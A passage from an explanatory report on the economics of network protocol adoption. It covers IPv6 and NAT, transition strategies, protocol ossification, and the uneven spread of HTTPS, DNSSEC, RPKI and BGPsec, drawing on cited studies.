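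Protocols that prove who sent a message face an additional obstacle. Suppose Bob adopts a system for signing email and receives an unsigned message that appears to come from Alice. If Alice signs all her mail, the message is a forgery, but if she has not adopted the system, it may be real, and Bob cannot tell which. If he accepts unsigned mail, he loses most of the system's protection, and if he rejects it, he cuts himself off from everyone who has not adopted. The benefit of adopting must therefore outweigh the loss of those contacts as well as the cost of the software, which raises the critical mass.

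Ozment and Schechter list six ways to get adoption started. Two of them are subsidies, which can include paying for better tools, and coordinated starts. The other four are:

- **A global mandate** penalises everyone who does not adopt. In the example of 100 networks, the penalty would have to exceed 30 a year to move the first network.
- **A partial mandate** applies only to enough users to reach critical mass, after which the rest have their own reasons to join.
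- **Bundling** combines the protocol with something that is useful straight away.
- **Subnetwork adoption** starts inside an organisation that is large enough to benefit on its own. Companies first bought fax machines to connect their own offices.

Subnetwork adoption worked well for SSH, a protocol for controlling a remote computer securely. People mostly use it to reach their own organisation's machines, so an organisation that switched got nearly the full benefit at once. The new command also worked much like the ones it replaced, so switching was easy.

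A standard that is mandatory for only some adopters can fail to spread to the rest. Visa and Mastercard required online shops to use HTTPS, the secure version of the protocol that carries web pages, and it became common among shops and banks. But by 2006 there were fewer than 300,000 HTTPS certificates in use, while the .com domain alone had 40 million registered names. The mandate gave websites that didn't handle card payments little reason to adopt HTTPS.

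Mandates also leave some users worse off, because a protocol that benefits users as a group may still cost some of them more than they gain from it. Those who benefit could in principle compensate those who lose, but Ozment and Schechter point out that the gains are often spread thinly over many people, which makes the money hard to collect. A government that imposes a mandate must therefore either pay the losers' costs or expect them to resist.

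Sweden's domain registry, .SE, tried several of these approaches with DNSSEC, which protects the Internet's address directory from forgery. According to Lear (2014), *Report from the IAB Workshop on Internet Technology Adoption and Transition (ITAT)*, the registry first charged extra for DNSSEC, which did not work very well. It then helped pay for free software to make the protocol easier to run and gave the companies that sell domain names an incentive to support it. The Swedish government also paid local communities to protect their own domains. Workshop participants doubted that every registry could do the same, since some have profit margins too thin to pay for discounts.

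### What early adopters can gain

Going first looks better when several standards compete and users haven't settled on one. Farrell and Saloner also showed in their 1985 paper that a firm with given preferences does better by choosing earlier. Farrell and Klemperer call this the New Hampshire Theorem, after the state whose early primary gives it extra influence over American presidential elections.

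Suppose two companies want to share a file format but disagree about which. If both use format A, the first company gains 3 and the second gains 1. If both use format B, the first gains 1 and the second gains 3. If they use different formats, neither gains anything. If one company visibly commits to the format it prefers, the other will adopt it too, because gaining 1 is better than gaining nothing.

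Leading is risky in the two-stage model of the previous section because a firm has to guess whether others will follow. Here, the company that commits to a format knows that the other will follow. But the commitment must be hard to undo, or the other company could hold out.

The theorem implies that early adopters' preferences influence the final choice of standard more than later adopters' do, and Farrell and Klemperer think early adopters often have too much influence. Companies can also gain influence by helping to write the standard. Farrell and Klemperer observe that active members of standards organisations tend to have vested interests, which may be why they are willing to bear the cost of taking part.

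A company that owns the new technology may also offer early adopters the low introductory price mentioned in the previous section, but an open protocol has no seller to offer one.

A reputation for adopting early can work like the stand-alone benefit in the table if customers notice and care. Unlike a network effect, this benefit probably shrinks as competitors adopt the standard, because the company stands out less. It is therefore most useful early on, when few others have adopted and the network effect is still weak.

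Some systems pay early adopters directly. Bitcoin gives new coins to the people who run its network, at a rate that falls exponentially. Lear's workshop discussed this as one reason why Bitcoin had survived bad press, legal uncertainty and security breaches. People could also exchange the coins for ordinary money, and some valued them for their own sake. The workshop thought that other protocols might be able to copy the early rewards and the links to existing systems. The rewards seem difficult to copy, however, because Bitcoin is a form of money, while most protocols produce nothing that their designers could hand out.

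### The value of waiting

A network operator that waits can see how well a standard works before adopting it. Choi (1997), in *Herd Behavior, the 'Penguin Effect,' and the Suppression of Informational Diffusion*, studied markets in which users learn from earlier adopters and want to be compatible with them. He found that this combination makes people cautious and inclined to cluster on the same technology. The first user of a new technology gives everyone else useful information, but may end up as its only user if the results are disappointing.

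Waiting can also be good for the industry as a whole, because something better may come along. Farrell and Klemperer note that in 1888 there was clearly some chance that someone would later invent a better typewriter keyboard, but nobody was in a position to pay typists to wait for it. They argue that the market was a poor test of whether waiting would have been worthwhile, without claiming that it would have been.

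The rewards for being first can therefore make people move too soon. Weeds (2000) modelled two firms deciding when to adopt a technology with uncertain returns. Adoption is irreversible, and the firms benefit both from being first and from being compatible. When each firm fears that the other will adopt first, the leader adopts too early. Weeds also found that the firms adopt together less often than would be best for them. A generous reward for the first adopter could thus make coordinated adoption less likely.

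Adopting a standard first is worthwhile if the standard is useful even when no one else uses it, if early adopters get a reward that later ones cannot, or if the first adopter can persuade enough others to follow soon. These advantages have to be larger when the standard's future is uncertain or the investment is hard to reverse.

Suppose one of the 100 networks can try the protocol for a year at a cost of 30 and drop it if nobody follows. Full adoption would be worth 690 to it over the following ten years. If the other networks will decide without regard to what it does, it should wait, because it can join them later and avoid the 30. But if going first raises the chance that everyone follows by 5 percentage points, its influence is worth 34.5 (5% of 690), which is more than the trial costs.

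One of 100 equal-sized networks is unlikely to have that much influence, but a very large one might. Farrell and Klemperer note that large users may also lose less while they wait for others to join, and that inertia is weaker in a fast-growing market, where new users soon outnumber existing ones.

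## What happens when a new version cannot talk to the old one?

Even a very large network cannot switch to IPv6 and drop IPv4, because a machine that has only IPv6 cannot exchange packets directly with one that has only IPv4. Every packet starts with a header containing the sender's and receiver's addresses. IPv4 addresses are 32 bits long, which allows about 4.3 billion of them, while IPv6 addresses are 128 bits long. An IPv4-only machine cannot fit the longer address in its headers, so it can neither contact an IPv6-only machine nor reply to one. Routers use the same header to decide where to send the packet next, so they must support the new format too.

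### Could a longer address have been compatible?

The designers of IPv6 at first expected to avoid this problem. *The Hidden Standards War* (Kuerbis and Mueller, 2019) quotes a January 1995 description of the leading proposal as an ordinary software upgrade that would work with IPv4. The study was paid for by ICANN, which coordinates the Internet's names and addresses. The designers dropped the goal of compatibility with IPv4 after finding that they knew of no way to make headers with addresses of different sizes work together. APNIC also reports that early attempts to design a protocol that could absorb IPv4 unchanged were not viable.

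A new protocol can reserve part of its address range for the old addresses, so that new machines can identify old ones. But old software cannot identify every new machine, because it can handle only 4.3 billion distinct addresses and the longer addresses are meant to provide more than that. Either the old machines need new software, or something between the old and new machines has to translate.

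Many protocols avoid this problem by having the two ends agree on a version before they start. *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms* (Thomson and Pauly, 2021) explains that this is difficult or even impossible for addresses, because every router on any path the packets might take would also have to agree.

Some incompatibility was therefore unavoidable, but IPv6 could have worked better when it arrived. Guérin (2018), in *Network Technology Adoption*, reports that barely 40% of the websites his group tested from the United States in 2009 were as good over IPv6 as over IPv4, compared with 80% by 2013.

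Guérin and his colleagues also classified about 250 IETF standards as successes or failures and looked for features that predicted the result. Standards were much more likely to fail if they faced an established rival or lacked backward compatibility, meaning the ability to work with systems that use only the earlier version. Their model gave IPv6 a 1.5% chance of success, which rose to 75% when they removed three of its handicaps. But the handicap that mattered most was the need to change other protocols, which Guérin accepts was probably unavoidable with a longer address. The model also assumed that IPv6 added no real value beyond IPv4, which stopped being true for growing networks once IPv4 addresses ran short.

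### Running both

The IETF published its first transition plan within a year of publishing IPv6. It recommended that machines run both versions, an arrangement called dual stack, or carry IPv6 packets inside IPv4 ones. Machines running both would use IPv6 with each other and IPv4 with the rest. Once all machines had IPv6, operators could retire IPv4.

This was a reasonable plan for the Internet of 1995, which had about 1,200 networks and 4.8 million devices, according to APNIC's *Ossification and the Internet* (2025). Many companies had already moved to IPv4 from older office networking systems by running both for a while. But manufacturers were struggling to meet consumer demand for IPv4 equipment and had little capacity left for IPv6. The Internet now has 77,000 networks and some 30 billion devices.

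Kuerbis and Mueller consider dual stack fatally flawed as an economic plan. The main reason to adopt IPv6 is the shortage of IPv4 addresses, but a dual-stack machine still needs an IPv4 address, so adopting IPv6 doesn't relieve the shortage until nearly everyone else has adopted it too. The adopter also pays the whole cost of staying compatible, including writing two sets of firewall rules and finding the applications that break. A network that stays with IPv4 pays nothing extra and can still reach everyone.

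In the earlier example of two firms, a firm that stayed behind lost 0.4 when the other switched, and this loss persuaded reluctant firms to follow. Dual stack removes that loss. Kuerbis and Mueller therefore argue that IPv6 adoption is not a coordination game until the very end, because one network's move puts almost no pressure on the rest. They also reject the common claim that a network does best by moving last. If that were true for every network, none would have moved, but some moved early.

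### Sharing addresses instead

Network address translation (NAT) was an easier remedy that each network could install alone. A home router with NAT has one public address and gives each device a private address that is valid only on the home network. When a laptop sends a packet to a website, the router replaces the laptop's private address with its own public address and a port number that identifies the connection, then records the change in a table. When the reply arrives at that port, the router looks up the laptop in the table and forwards the packet to it.

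Kuerbis and Mueller estimate that NAT allows about 2 billion active IPv4 addresses to serve 20 billion devices. Its main drawback is that an outside machine cannot easily start a connection to a device behind the router. Engineers found workarounds, and Thaler notes that those who installed them got the benefit themselves. Each workaround reduced the incentive to adopt IPv6.

In 1994 an engineer at the research company BBN had warned the IETF that the new protocol might not offer enough to compete with IPv4 and address translation. A year earlier, an IETF session had declared it unacceptable to let the market decide.

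A market in IPv4 addresses also stretched the supply. Early in the Internet's history, organisations had received large blocks with little scrutiny, and Kuerbis and Mueller cite an estimate that nearly 40% of the IPv4 range was allocated this way. Once the registries allowed sales, higher prices brought unused addresses onto the market. The median price in one set of auctions rose from about $8 in 2014 to $17 in 2018. Since 2024, according to Jacobs, Amazon has charged its cloud customers half a cent an hour for each public IPv4 address, or about $44 a year.

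### Which networks gain by moving

Kuerbis and Mueller compare the cost of growing a network with and without IPv6. A network that stays on IPv4 alone has to buy more IPv4 addresses and run more NAT as it grows. If it adopts IPv6, it pays to set up IPv6 and to stay compatible with IPv4, but the new addresses cost almost nothing. A network that is not growing saves nothing by adopting IPv6.

They also modelled how many IPv4 addresses different networks would need over 15 years after adopting IPv6.

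| Network | Growth in users | IPv6 share of its traffic | Need for IPv4 addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large mobile operator | 15% a year | 44%, rising by a twentieth each year | Rises for about 10 years, then falls steeply |
| Mobile operator whose growth slows after 7 or 8 years | Levels off | Rises faster | Starts falling after 4 years and is near zero by year 15 |
| Company with 10,000 users | 2% a year | 22%, rising slowly | Rises modestly |
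| Cloud provider with 60 million users | Fast, then slower | 20%, levelling off at 70–73% | Falls for 5 years, then rises again |

The need for IPv4 addresses depends on the number of users and the share of their traffic that still uses IPv4. Until IPv6 carries about 74% of its traffic, the mobile operator in the first row adds users faster than that share shrinks, so its need for IPv4 addresses grows to roughly twice what it was at the start. With an unchanged mix of traffic, it would grow to more than four times the starting number. The company in the third row would need only 1,000 to 1,500 extra addresses, worth at most about $26,000 at 2018 prices, so under the model it has no good reason to rebuild its network.

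T-Mobile USA resembles the operator in the first row. It added nearly 42 million subscribers between 2012 and 2018. It gave handsets only IPv6 addresses and translated their traffic when they contacted older websites, which it estimated would halve the cost of NAT. It could do the translation on its existing equipment. But its progress also depended on other companies. The share of its users with IPv6 fell in late 2015, probably because it was promoting an iPhone that supported only IPv4. Apple's next models supported IPv6, and from June 2016 Apple required every new app in its store to work on an IPv6-only network. By 2017 nearly 75% of T-Mobile's users had IPv6.

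New networks had the least reason to prefer IPv4. APNIC gives the example of Reliance Jio, an Indian mobile operator with no old equipment, and says IPv6 can reduce a new entrant's total costs. Even so, Jio bought more than 2 million IPv4 addresses because its customers still had to reach the rest of the Internet. By April 2026, 75% of Google's users in India were connecting over IPv6, according to Root.cz's *Google hlásí 50 % uživatelů přistupujících po IPv6*.

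Cheap IPv4 addresses slow the switch to IPv6. *Migrating to IPv6* (Nikkhah and Guérin, 2014) models Internet providers that set prices, users who choose a connection and websites that decide whether to support IPv6. In this model, if IPv4 addresses stay cheap for too long, the switch can take much longer and cost more, because providers have little reason to discount IPv6 connections.

Kuerbis and Mueller found no appreciable IPv6 use in 169 of 215 economies between 2015 and 2017. Richer countries tended to use it more, with a correlation of about 0.5 between IPv6 use and income per head. Kuerbis and Mueller write that income explains nearly half of the variation between countries, but a correlation of 0.5 means it explains only a quarter. Use could vary just as much within a country. Among the four biggest networks in a single market, it ranged from nothing to 80%, which fits the researchers'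 view that each network decides for itself.

### What governments achieved

According to Thaler, South Korea and Japan offered tax incentives for IPv6, and Belgium and Singapore required private companies to support it, but few of these measures were valuable enough to make much difference.

Belgium may be an exception. Its IPv6 use reached 59% in Kuerbis and Mueller's data, the highest of any country, while Singapore's fluctuated around 5%. Three of Belgium's four largest networks moved to IPv6 at about the same time. Some people attributed this to a conversation between the regulator and the leading providers, so the Belgian government may have helped more by bringing competitors together than by issuing an order.

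Governments are also large customers. *The Nine Lives of an Early Adopter* (2026), from ARIN, the North American address registry, quotes a member of ARIN's advisory council as saying that the US government now rejects bids from vendors that cannot demonstrate IPv6 support. This gives vendors a reason to build IPv6 support, though not necessarily to use it. Many cloud companies added IPv6 to qualify for government contracts while still earning most of their revenue over IPv4.

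In October 2026 Brazil reached 60% on APNIC's measure of IPv6 adoption. Telecompaper's *Brazil achieves milestone as 60% of internet users adopt IPv6* credits two decades of investment, policy and training. But in 2017 Thaler found little sign that the registries' training and lower fees had much effect.

### Why the worldwide figures still disagree

Some of the gap between APNIC's 40% and Google's 50% comes from comparing different dates. APNIC reported 40% in June 2025 and 42% the following April. Google's count first passed 50% on a Saturday, and Jacobs reports that it later moved between 45% and 50%. Google's count tends to peak at weekends, probably because people then use phones and home connections instead of office networks, where IPv6 is much rarer.

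Most of the remaining gap comes from APNIC's weighting by country, and China makes that weighting less reliable. APNIC's test depends on Google's advertising, and China blocks Google. Kuerbis and Mueller therefore considered the Chinese figures inconclusive, although Chinese engineers told them adoption was indeed low at the time. If China has a fifth of the world's Internet users, an error of 20 percentage points there would move APNIC's worldwide figure by 4 points.

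On the same assumption about China's size, adding China to Google's count would raise the worldwide figure to only 60%, even if everyone there used IPv6. Jordi Palet, commenting on APNIC's article, guessed that the true figure would be above 65% if Google could measure China, which is impossible on that assumption.

### Flag day, coexistence or translation

Thaler describes two ways to replace a protocol when the new one cannot work with the old. On a flag day, everyone switches at once. Under coexistence, both protocols run until the old one is no longer needed. In the meantime, a translator can connect users of one with users of the other.

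The Internet's protocols began with a flag day. The specifications for TCP/IP came out in September 1981, and on 1 January 1983 ARPANET, the research network from which the Internet grew, permanently disabled the previous protocol, NCP. Bucknall and colleagues describe ARPANET as a US Department of Defense project with a small, closed community of users, mostly academics. The people in charge could turn off NCP, and anyone who had not switched lost access, whereas nobody has the power to turn off IPv4.

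American television also had a fixed date, because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) required full-power stations to stop analogue broadcasts by 12 June 2009. Stations had already been broadcasting digital signals alongside the analogue ones, and viewers could buy a converter box for an old set, so this was not a pure flag day. Without the deadline, the two signals might have coexisted for as long as anyone kept an old television. It helped that the FCC licensed every station.

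World IPv6 Launch set 6 June 2012 as a common date for adding the new protocol without removing the old one. CircleID's *Google’s IPv6 Stats Hit 12% on Fourth Anniversary of World IPv6 Launch* (2016) reports that hundreds of networks and thousands of websites, including Facebook, Google and Yahoo, permanently turned on IPv6. Large Internet providers committed to enabling it for at least 1% of their users. The shared date reassured competitors, as described earlier, and gave equipment makers a deadline.

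The share of Google's users on IPv6 rose from under 1% in June 2012 to 12% four years later. The launch probably contributed. The few large content companies that took part accounted for 60–70% of T-Mobile's traffic, so T-Mobile could move most of its traffic to IPv6 without waiting for thousands of small websites. But the global pool of IPv4 addresses had run out in February 2011, and, according to Guérin, IPv6's quality problems ended the same year. Adoption would probably have risen without the launch, though perhaps more slowly.

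### The cost of a long overlap

Running both protocols lets each network upgrade when it chooses, but networks that have upgraded must keep the old protocol to communicate with those that have not. Suppose 99 of 100 networks have adopted a new protocol, and keeping the old one costs each of them 10 a year. Upgrading would cost the last network 200 and gain it nothing. Until it upgrades, the others together pay 990 a year to stay in contact with it. They would save money by paying for its upgrade, but someone would have to collect the contributions, and the real Internet has thousands of holdouts.

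The 99 could instead threaten to turn off the old protocol. Kuerbis and Mueller doubt that major providers would turn off IPv4, because keeping it would cost each of them little by then. In 2019 they expected IPv4 and IPv6 to coexist for another 20 years.

The total cost also grows during the overlap because people keep installing devices that use the old protocol. Most of today's IPv4 devices did not exist when the IETF chose dual stack.

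Running both can also hide faults. At the meeting that ARIN describes, Nick Buraglio of ESnet, the US Department of Energy's research network, pointed out that when IPv6 breaks on a dual-stack machine, it falls back to IPv4 and nobody notices. ESnet has run two floors of its offices on IPv6 alone for nearly six years. Removing IPv4 exposed gaps in software, hardware and documentation, which ESnet could ask vendors to fix.

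Attackers benefit from the overlap too. Thaler warns that two protocols give them twice as much to attack and let them pick the weaker one. For example, a company may have strict firewall rules for IPv4 but forget to write equivalent ones for IPv6. If two machines negotiate which protocol to use, an attacker may force them onto the weaker one by claiming not to understand the stronger one. Bucknall and colleagues make a similar point about old versions of a single protocol, and count it among the reasons security is hard to add later.

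### What translators change

T-Mobile uses translation to avoid the expense of running two full networks. Its internal network carries only IPv6. Phones connect directly to IPv6 websites, and a translator at the edge of the network handles connections to IPv4 websites. If an old app supports only IPv4, software on the phone first converts its traffic to IPv6. However, Kuerbis and Mueller find that T-Mobile still needs as many public IPv4 addresses as it would with dual stack.

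A translator between two versions can usually handle differences in format but almost never differences in meaning. Because it sits between the two systems, it can also interfere with end-to-end security, and it is an attractive target for attackers.

Using an early model, Guérin and Hosanagar found in *Fostering IPv6 Migration* (2010) that translators between IPv4 and IPv6 might either help or discourage IPv6 adoption. Translators help early adopters by making an IPv6-only connection useful from the first day. But if IPv6 users can already reach a website through a good translator, its owner has less reason to support IPv6 directly. Nikkhah and Guérin conclude that making translation too good does not help adoption.

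The model treats all websites as equally popular, so it may overstate the problem. T-Mobile needed only a few very large websites to support IPv6 to avoid translating most of its traffic. Those websites already supported it, and T-Mobile could tolerate translating traffic for the remaining IPv4 websites.

### Planning the change

Thaler recommends that a transition plan include:

- an account of what people are already using, including departures from the published standard;
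- the incentives of everyone who has to act;
- the phases of the transition, with criteria for moving from one to the next;
- a way to measure success;
- a fallback if something goes wrong;
- a way to tell those affected and hear their objections.

He generally prefers criteria to dates, because nobody can impose a timetable on uncoordinated networks across the Internet. A plan might, for example, remove the old protocol once its use falls below a set level. The plan should also cover how to retire any translators.

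The IETF's first plan for IPv6 had phases but gave content companies and Internet providers little reason to begin them. World IPv6 Day and World IPv6 Launch improved on that plan in several ways. The organisers announced measurements and fallback plans in advance, and the Internet Society, which was independent of the IETF, publicised the events to companies that might never read an IETF document.

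### Features that stop working when nobody uses them

Protocol designers often include a version number or a range of reserved values so that the protocol can be changed later. These extension points can fail if nobody uses them for years, because equipment makers build products that work with the traffic they see every day and may break when something new appears. Engineers call the resulting resistance to change ossification.

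Every IP packet begins with a version number that was meant to let equipment tell versions apart. For years the number was almost always 4, and some equipment assumed that every packet had an IPv4 header. According to Thomson and Pauly, this helped make the version number useless on Ethernet, the usual technology for local networks, so IPv6 packets needed a separate identifying code there.

The designers of IPv4 also reserved a large block of addresses without saying what it was for. Engineers later assigned half of it to multicast. The other half contains about 268 million addresses, a sixteenth of all IPv4 addresses, and nobody has managed to put it to use.

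NAT made this problem worse for the protocols that run on top of IP. NAT relies on port numbers, and many NAT devices discard packets that use neither TCP nor UDP, the two established transport protocols. The designers of QUIC, a newer transport protocol for the web, therefore built it on top of UDP instead of directly on IP. QUIC also encrypts much of its control information so equipment along the path cannot read it and come to depend on it.

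Version negotiation can fail even when the specification is sound. In older versions of Transport Layer Security (TLS), which encrypts web connections, a browser announced the highest version it supported, and the server replied with the highest version they shared. Some servers and intermediate devices instead broke the connection when they received a version number they didn't recognize. This problem was so common that TLS 1.3 replaced the method with a new one.

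Engineers now try to prevent such failures by deliberately using the extension points. A technique called GREASE (Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility) reserves some values that will never mean anything, and a browser includes one at random in its list of options. A correct server ignores the value, while a faulty one fails immediately, when its maker can still fix it fairly easily.

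Thomson and Pauly caution that this tests only a small part of the mechanism. It does not work for the older TLS method, in which software announces the highest version it supports. It has revealed some faults in TLS, but its wider value is unproven. They have more trust in features that a protocol needs every day. Email software constantly receives unfamiliar header fields, so it has to ignore them correctly, which makes new fields easy to add. A protocol with further versions planned, such as the Model Context Protocol, is safer if its users have to handle version changes regularly.

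Engineers can sometimes recover an extension point that has stopped working. Explicit Congestion Notification, published in 2001, lets routers mark packets to warn of congestion instead of discarding them. Deployment stalled because some home routers crashed when they received marked packets and firewalls began to remove the marks. In the late 2000s, Linux and Windows servers began to accept the feature when another machine requested it, but did not request it themselves, which carried almost no risk. Thaler reports that support among the million most popular web servers rose from near zero in 2008 to 65% in late 2014. Routers still had to be set up to mark packets, and in 2017 Thaler could only hope that wider server support would give their operators a reason to do so.

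Some servers in the Internet's domain name system failed when they received messages that used an extension mechanism, so developers made other software try again without it. This workaround kept the faulty servers reachable but left their owners with little reason to fix them. By 2019 most servers supported the mechanism, and the makers of the software agreed to remove the workaround on a shared date, known as a flag day. Coordinating the change took an enormous effort, and a few servers that were still faulty became unreachable for most users.

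## Why did some Internet security standards spread and others stall?

A website that turns on HTTPS protects its visitors at once, even if no other site has it, and can still serve browsers that use plain HTTP. HTTPS therefore avoids the worst obstacles to IPv6 adoption, but it also spread slowly. Bucknall and colleagues report that the IETF published it as a standard in 2000, yet in 2017 half of the most popular websites still used HTTP by default, and most smaller sites did not support HTTPS at all.

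DNSSEC, which protects the directory of domain names, has spread much less. In Internet routing, one security standard now covers most routes, while a stronger one has hardly any users. Differences in who pays for each standard, who benefits, and what a lone adopter gains help explain these results.

### HTTPS and the cost of a certificate

Over plain HTTP, anyone on the path between a browser and a website can read or alter the page. HTTPS encrypts the connection, but this is little use if the browser has connected to an impostor. The website therefore has to present a certificate, in which an organisation that browsers recognise confirms that the encryption key belongs to the site's domain name.

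HTTPS certificates used to be expensive, and Bucknall and colleagues cite researchers who called installing them a "notoriously difficult process". The site's owner bore the cost, while much of the benefit went to visitors, whose passwords and reading habits HTTPS protected. Banks and online shops had more to gain from HTTPS than most other sites did, because they had their own losses to avoid and the card companies' rules to follow.

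Three changes made HTTPS more attractive to site owners. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Mozilla Foundation and the University of Michigan set up Let's Encrypt to issue free certificates and automate their installation. Browsers began to warn users about insecure connections. The US government required all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016.

The browser warning is a default set by a dominant platform. A few companies make the browsers that nearly everyone uses, so a change to one browser affects millions of sites whose owners had no part in the decision. The warning also shifts some of the burden of insecurity from visitors to site owners, who may now lose visitors. Apple put similar pressure on app developers when it required new apps to work over IPv6.

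### Can the three causes be separated?

Measurements of HTTPS from different years count different things, so they do not form a single growth curve.

| Date | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Certificates in use | Fewer than 1 for every 100 .com names |
| Late 2016 | Web traffic | Most of it encrypted |
| 2017 | Most popular websites | Half used HTTPS by default |
| 2017 | Smaller websites | Most did not support HTTPS |

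The 2016 entry comes from *No domain left behind* (Aertsen and Moura, 2016). The entry is compatible with the 2017 figures because a few very large sites carry much of the traffic. Aertsen and Moura also describe a fourth cause, an "encryption rush" among technology companies after the 2013 revelations about surveillance by the US National Security Agency.

Let's Encrypt's first full year and the federal deadline both fell in 2016, so we cannot tell from the overall trend how much each contributed. It is more useful to look at which sites each could have affected. The mandate applied directly only to federal websites, a tiny part of the web, though it may have set an example. Free certificates mattered most to sites with little money, and Aertsen and Moura found that Let's Encrypt was reaching the cheaper end of the hosting market.

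Counting certificates overstates that effect. *Shedding Light on the Adoption of Let's Encrypt* (2016), a study from Carnegie Mellon University, found that only 54% of domains with a Let's Encrypt certificate were using it. A few domains had obtained a large share of the certificates, and anecdotal evidence suggested that some popular sites had merely switched from another supplier.

Free certificates and browser warnings may also have depended on each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small site earns 1,000 a year and a browser warning would drive away 5% of that income, or 50. A paid certificate costs 150 including the work, and a free one takes time worth 10. The warning would then give the site a financial reason to get the free certificate but not the paid one, and without the warning it would have no such reason to get either.

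- With a warning but no free certificates, the owner would pay 150 to save 50, and does nothing.
- With free certificates but no warning, the owner would pay 10 and gain nothing personally, and again does nothing.
- With both, the owner pays 10 to save 50, and adopts.

The credit for this site's adoption can't be divided between the warnings and free certificates. A site earning 10,000 would adopt because of the warning alone, since it would otherwise lose 500. The warnings therefore probably did more to persuade larger sites, while smaller ones also needed free certificates. Browser makers also had a practical reason to wait for cheap certificates, because people soon learn to ignore a warning that appears on most of the web.

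### DNSSEC needs two groups to act

To visit a website, a computer first asks a server called a resolver for the address that goes with the site's name. The user's Internet provider usually runs the resolver. An attacker who gets a false answer accepted can send the user to a different site. With DNSSEC, the domain's owner signs its address records, and the resolver checks the signatures and rejects any answer that fails.

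DNSSEC protects a lookup only if the domain has signed its records and the user's resolver checks the signature. Suppose 5% of domains sign, 30% of users have resolvers that check, and users visit all domains equally. DNSSEC then protects 1.5% of lookups (5% of 30%). A domain owner who signs protects only 30% of visitors, and a provider that starts checking protects only 5% of its customers' lookups. Each group would have more reason to act if the other acted first.

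Both also take a risk. If a domain's owner lets a signature expire, users whose resolvers check signatures can't reach the domain, while everyone else still can. To those users, their own provider appears to be at fault.

Bucknall and colleagues report that adoption of DNSSEC, which dates from 2005, is still below 10%. This figure appears to be the share of domains that are signed. The rate of checking could be much higher, because one large provider can turn on checking for millions of customers, whereas signing happens domain by domain. But checking only protects domains that are signed, so at that signing rate more than 90% of domains would be unprotected even if every resolver checked.

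HTTPS has probably weakened the case for DNSSEC as well. If a false DNS answer sends a browser to an impostor's server, the impostor normally has no valid certificate for the name, and the browser shows a warning. Address sharing similarly reduced the need for IPv6. DNSSEC still protects uses other than the web, but a website owner who already uses HTTPS gains less from it.

### Checking where a route begins

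The Internet consists of about 77,000 separately run networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange information about which addresses they can reach. A network announces its blocks of addresses to its neighbours, which add their own identifying numbers to the announcement and pass it on. BGP has no way to verify these announcements, so a network can announce addresses that belong to someone else and receive traffic meant for them. *Understanding the Stealthy BGP Hijacking Risk in the ROV Era* (2026) mentions attackers who used this weakness to redirect cryptocurrency payments to their own accounts.

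The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) certifies who holds each block of IP addresses. The holder can sign a record naming the network that may originate routes to that block. Other networks download these records and compare them with the route announcements they receive. A route is valid if it matches a record, invalid if it contradicts one, and unknown if no record covers it. Networks that check can reject invalid routes.

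In RPKI, as in DNSSEC, signing and checking depend on each other, but RPKI signing has gone much further. More than half of IPv4 routes had signed records by 2024, according to the Internet Society's *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone*. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) puts the share of valid routes at 60.3% in February 2026. Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026) reports that coverage of IPv4 and IPv6 routes together reached 67.4% on 29 June.

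Checking is well behind signing. APNIC found checking at only 26.6% of its measuring points worldwide. In the Asia-Pacific region the figure was 13.2%, even though 55.5% of IPv4 routes there were valid. The common statement that RPKI covers half or more of the Internet's routes therefore refers to signing.

Signing takes little effort, and a registry can do much of the work. *China Rolls out the ROAs*, by the network-monitoring company Kentik, describes how China's national registry raised the signed share of the country's routes from 4% to 81% between April and July 2026. Most of the growth came from a handful of very large records. *Routing Security Update* (Gorman, 2026) lists provider requirements, training and outreach as other reasons some networks sign. Signing does carry some risk. Kentik reports that a mistake in North Korea's new record cut off the whole country's small Internet.

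Checking carries more risk for the network that does it. APNIC lists operators' worries about losing traffic, old systems for setting up customers, and accidentally blocking legitimate routes. Many invalid routes are mistakes rather than attacks. *Beyond the Next Hop* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,838 blocks of IPv6 addresses with invalid routes. For two thirds of them, the same network was also announcing a larger block containing those addresses, and that announcement was not invalid. Computing power is a minor concern by comparison, since a complete check of the world's records took 35 seconds, according to APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026).

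### How much protection comes from partial checking

A network that checks routes also protects the customers who reach the Internet through it, so a few large networks can protect many small ones. *Securing BGP ASAP* (Furuness, Morris and colleagues, 2025) found strong evidence that 12 of the 19 largest networks, known as Tier 1s, check routes. Tier 1s don't buy service from any other network. Kentik finds that invalid routes rarely reach more than a third of the Internet.

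Adoption looks much worse when individual networks are counted. *Understanding the Stealthy BGP Hijacking Risk in the ROV Era* gives estimates of several hundred to just over 3,000 networks that check route origins, or at most about 4% of the total. *Beyond origin validation* (Servillo, Spadaccino and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 28,000 networks in which 36.2% did no checking and only 12.3% had full protection.

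Between April and July 2026, Tian and colleagues traced 169.5 million paths towards IPv6 addresses with invalid routes to see where traffic went. When another route existed that was not invalid, 88.6–97.2% of the traces with a clear direction went towards it. This cannot all be attributed to route checking, because a network may prefer the alternative for ordinary commercial reasons.

Partial checking works less well against an attacker who announces a smaller block of addresses inside the victim's larger one. Routers always prefer the more specific route, so they use the false one wherever no network has rejected it. In a simulation cited in *Understanding the Stealthy BGP Hijacking Risk in the ROV Era*, such attacks still succeeded 40% of the time when 60% of networks checked routes. A network that checks can still have its traffic misdirected if it passes that traffic to a neighbour that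 has accepted the false route.

### Why BGPsec did not follow

Checking the origin also doesn't stop an attacker from announcing a false path that ends at the rightful network, as if the attacker's network were directly connected to it. The announcement can pass the check because its origin is correct.

BGPsec closes this gap by having every network on the path sign the announcement before passing it on. The IETF published it in 2017, and Servillo and colleagues describe it as "essentially undeployed". If even one network on the path has not adopted it, the signatures are lost and the route becomes an ordinary one. If half of all networks, chosen at random, adopted BGPsec, a path through four networks would be fully signed only 6% of the time (½ × ½ × ½ × ½). With 90% adoption, the figure would be 66%.

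A lone adopter therefore gains nothing, yet it has to do extra computing, which Furuness and colleagues count among the main obstacles. Servillo and colleagues think that modern routers can handle the computing, and that managing the keys and records is now the greater burden.

### Could a few large networks start it?

*Let the Market Drive Deployment* (Gill, Schapira and Goldberg, 2011) proposed a way to spread path-checking protocols such as BGPsec without relying on concern for security. Internet providers earn money by carrying their customers' traffic. If networks with the protocol choose a secure path whenever two paths are otherwise equally good, a provider that adopts it will take traffic from competitors that have not.

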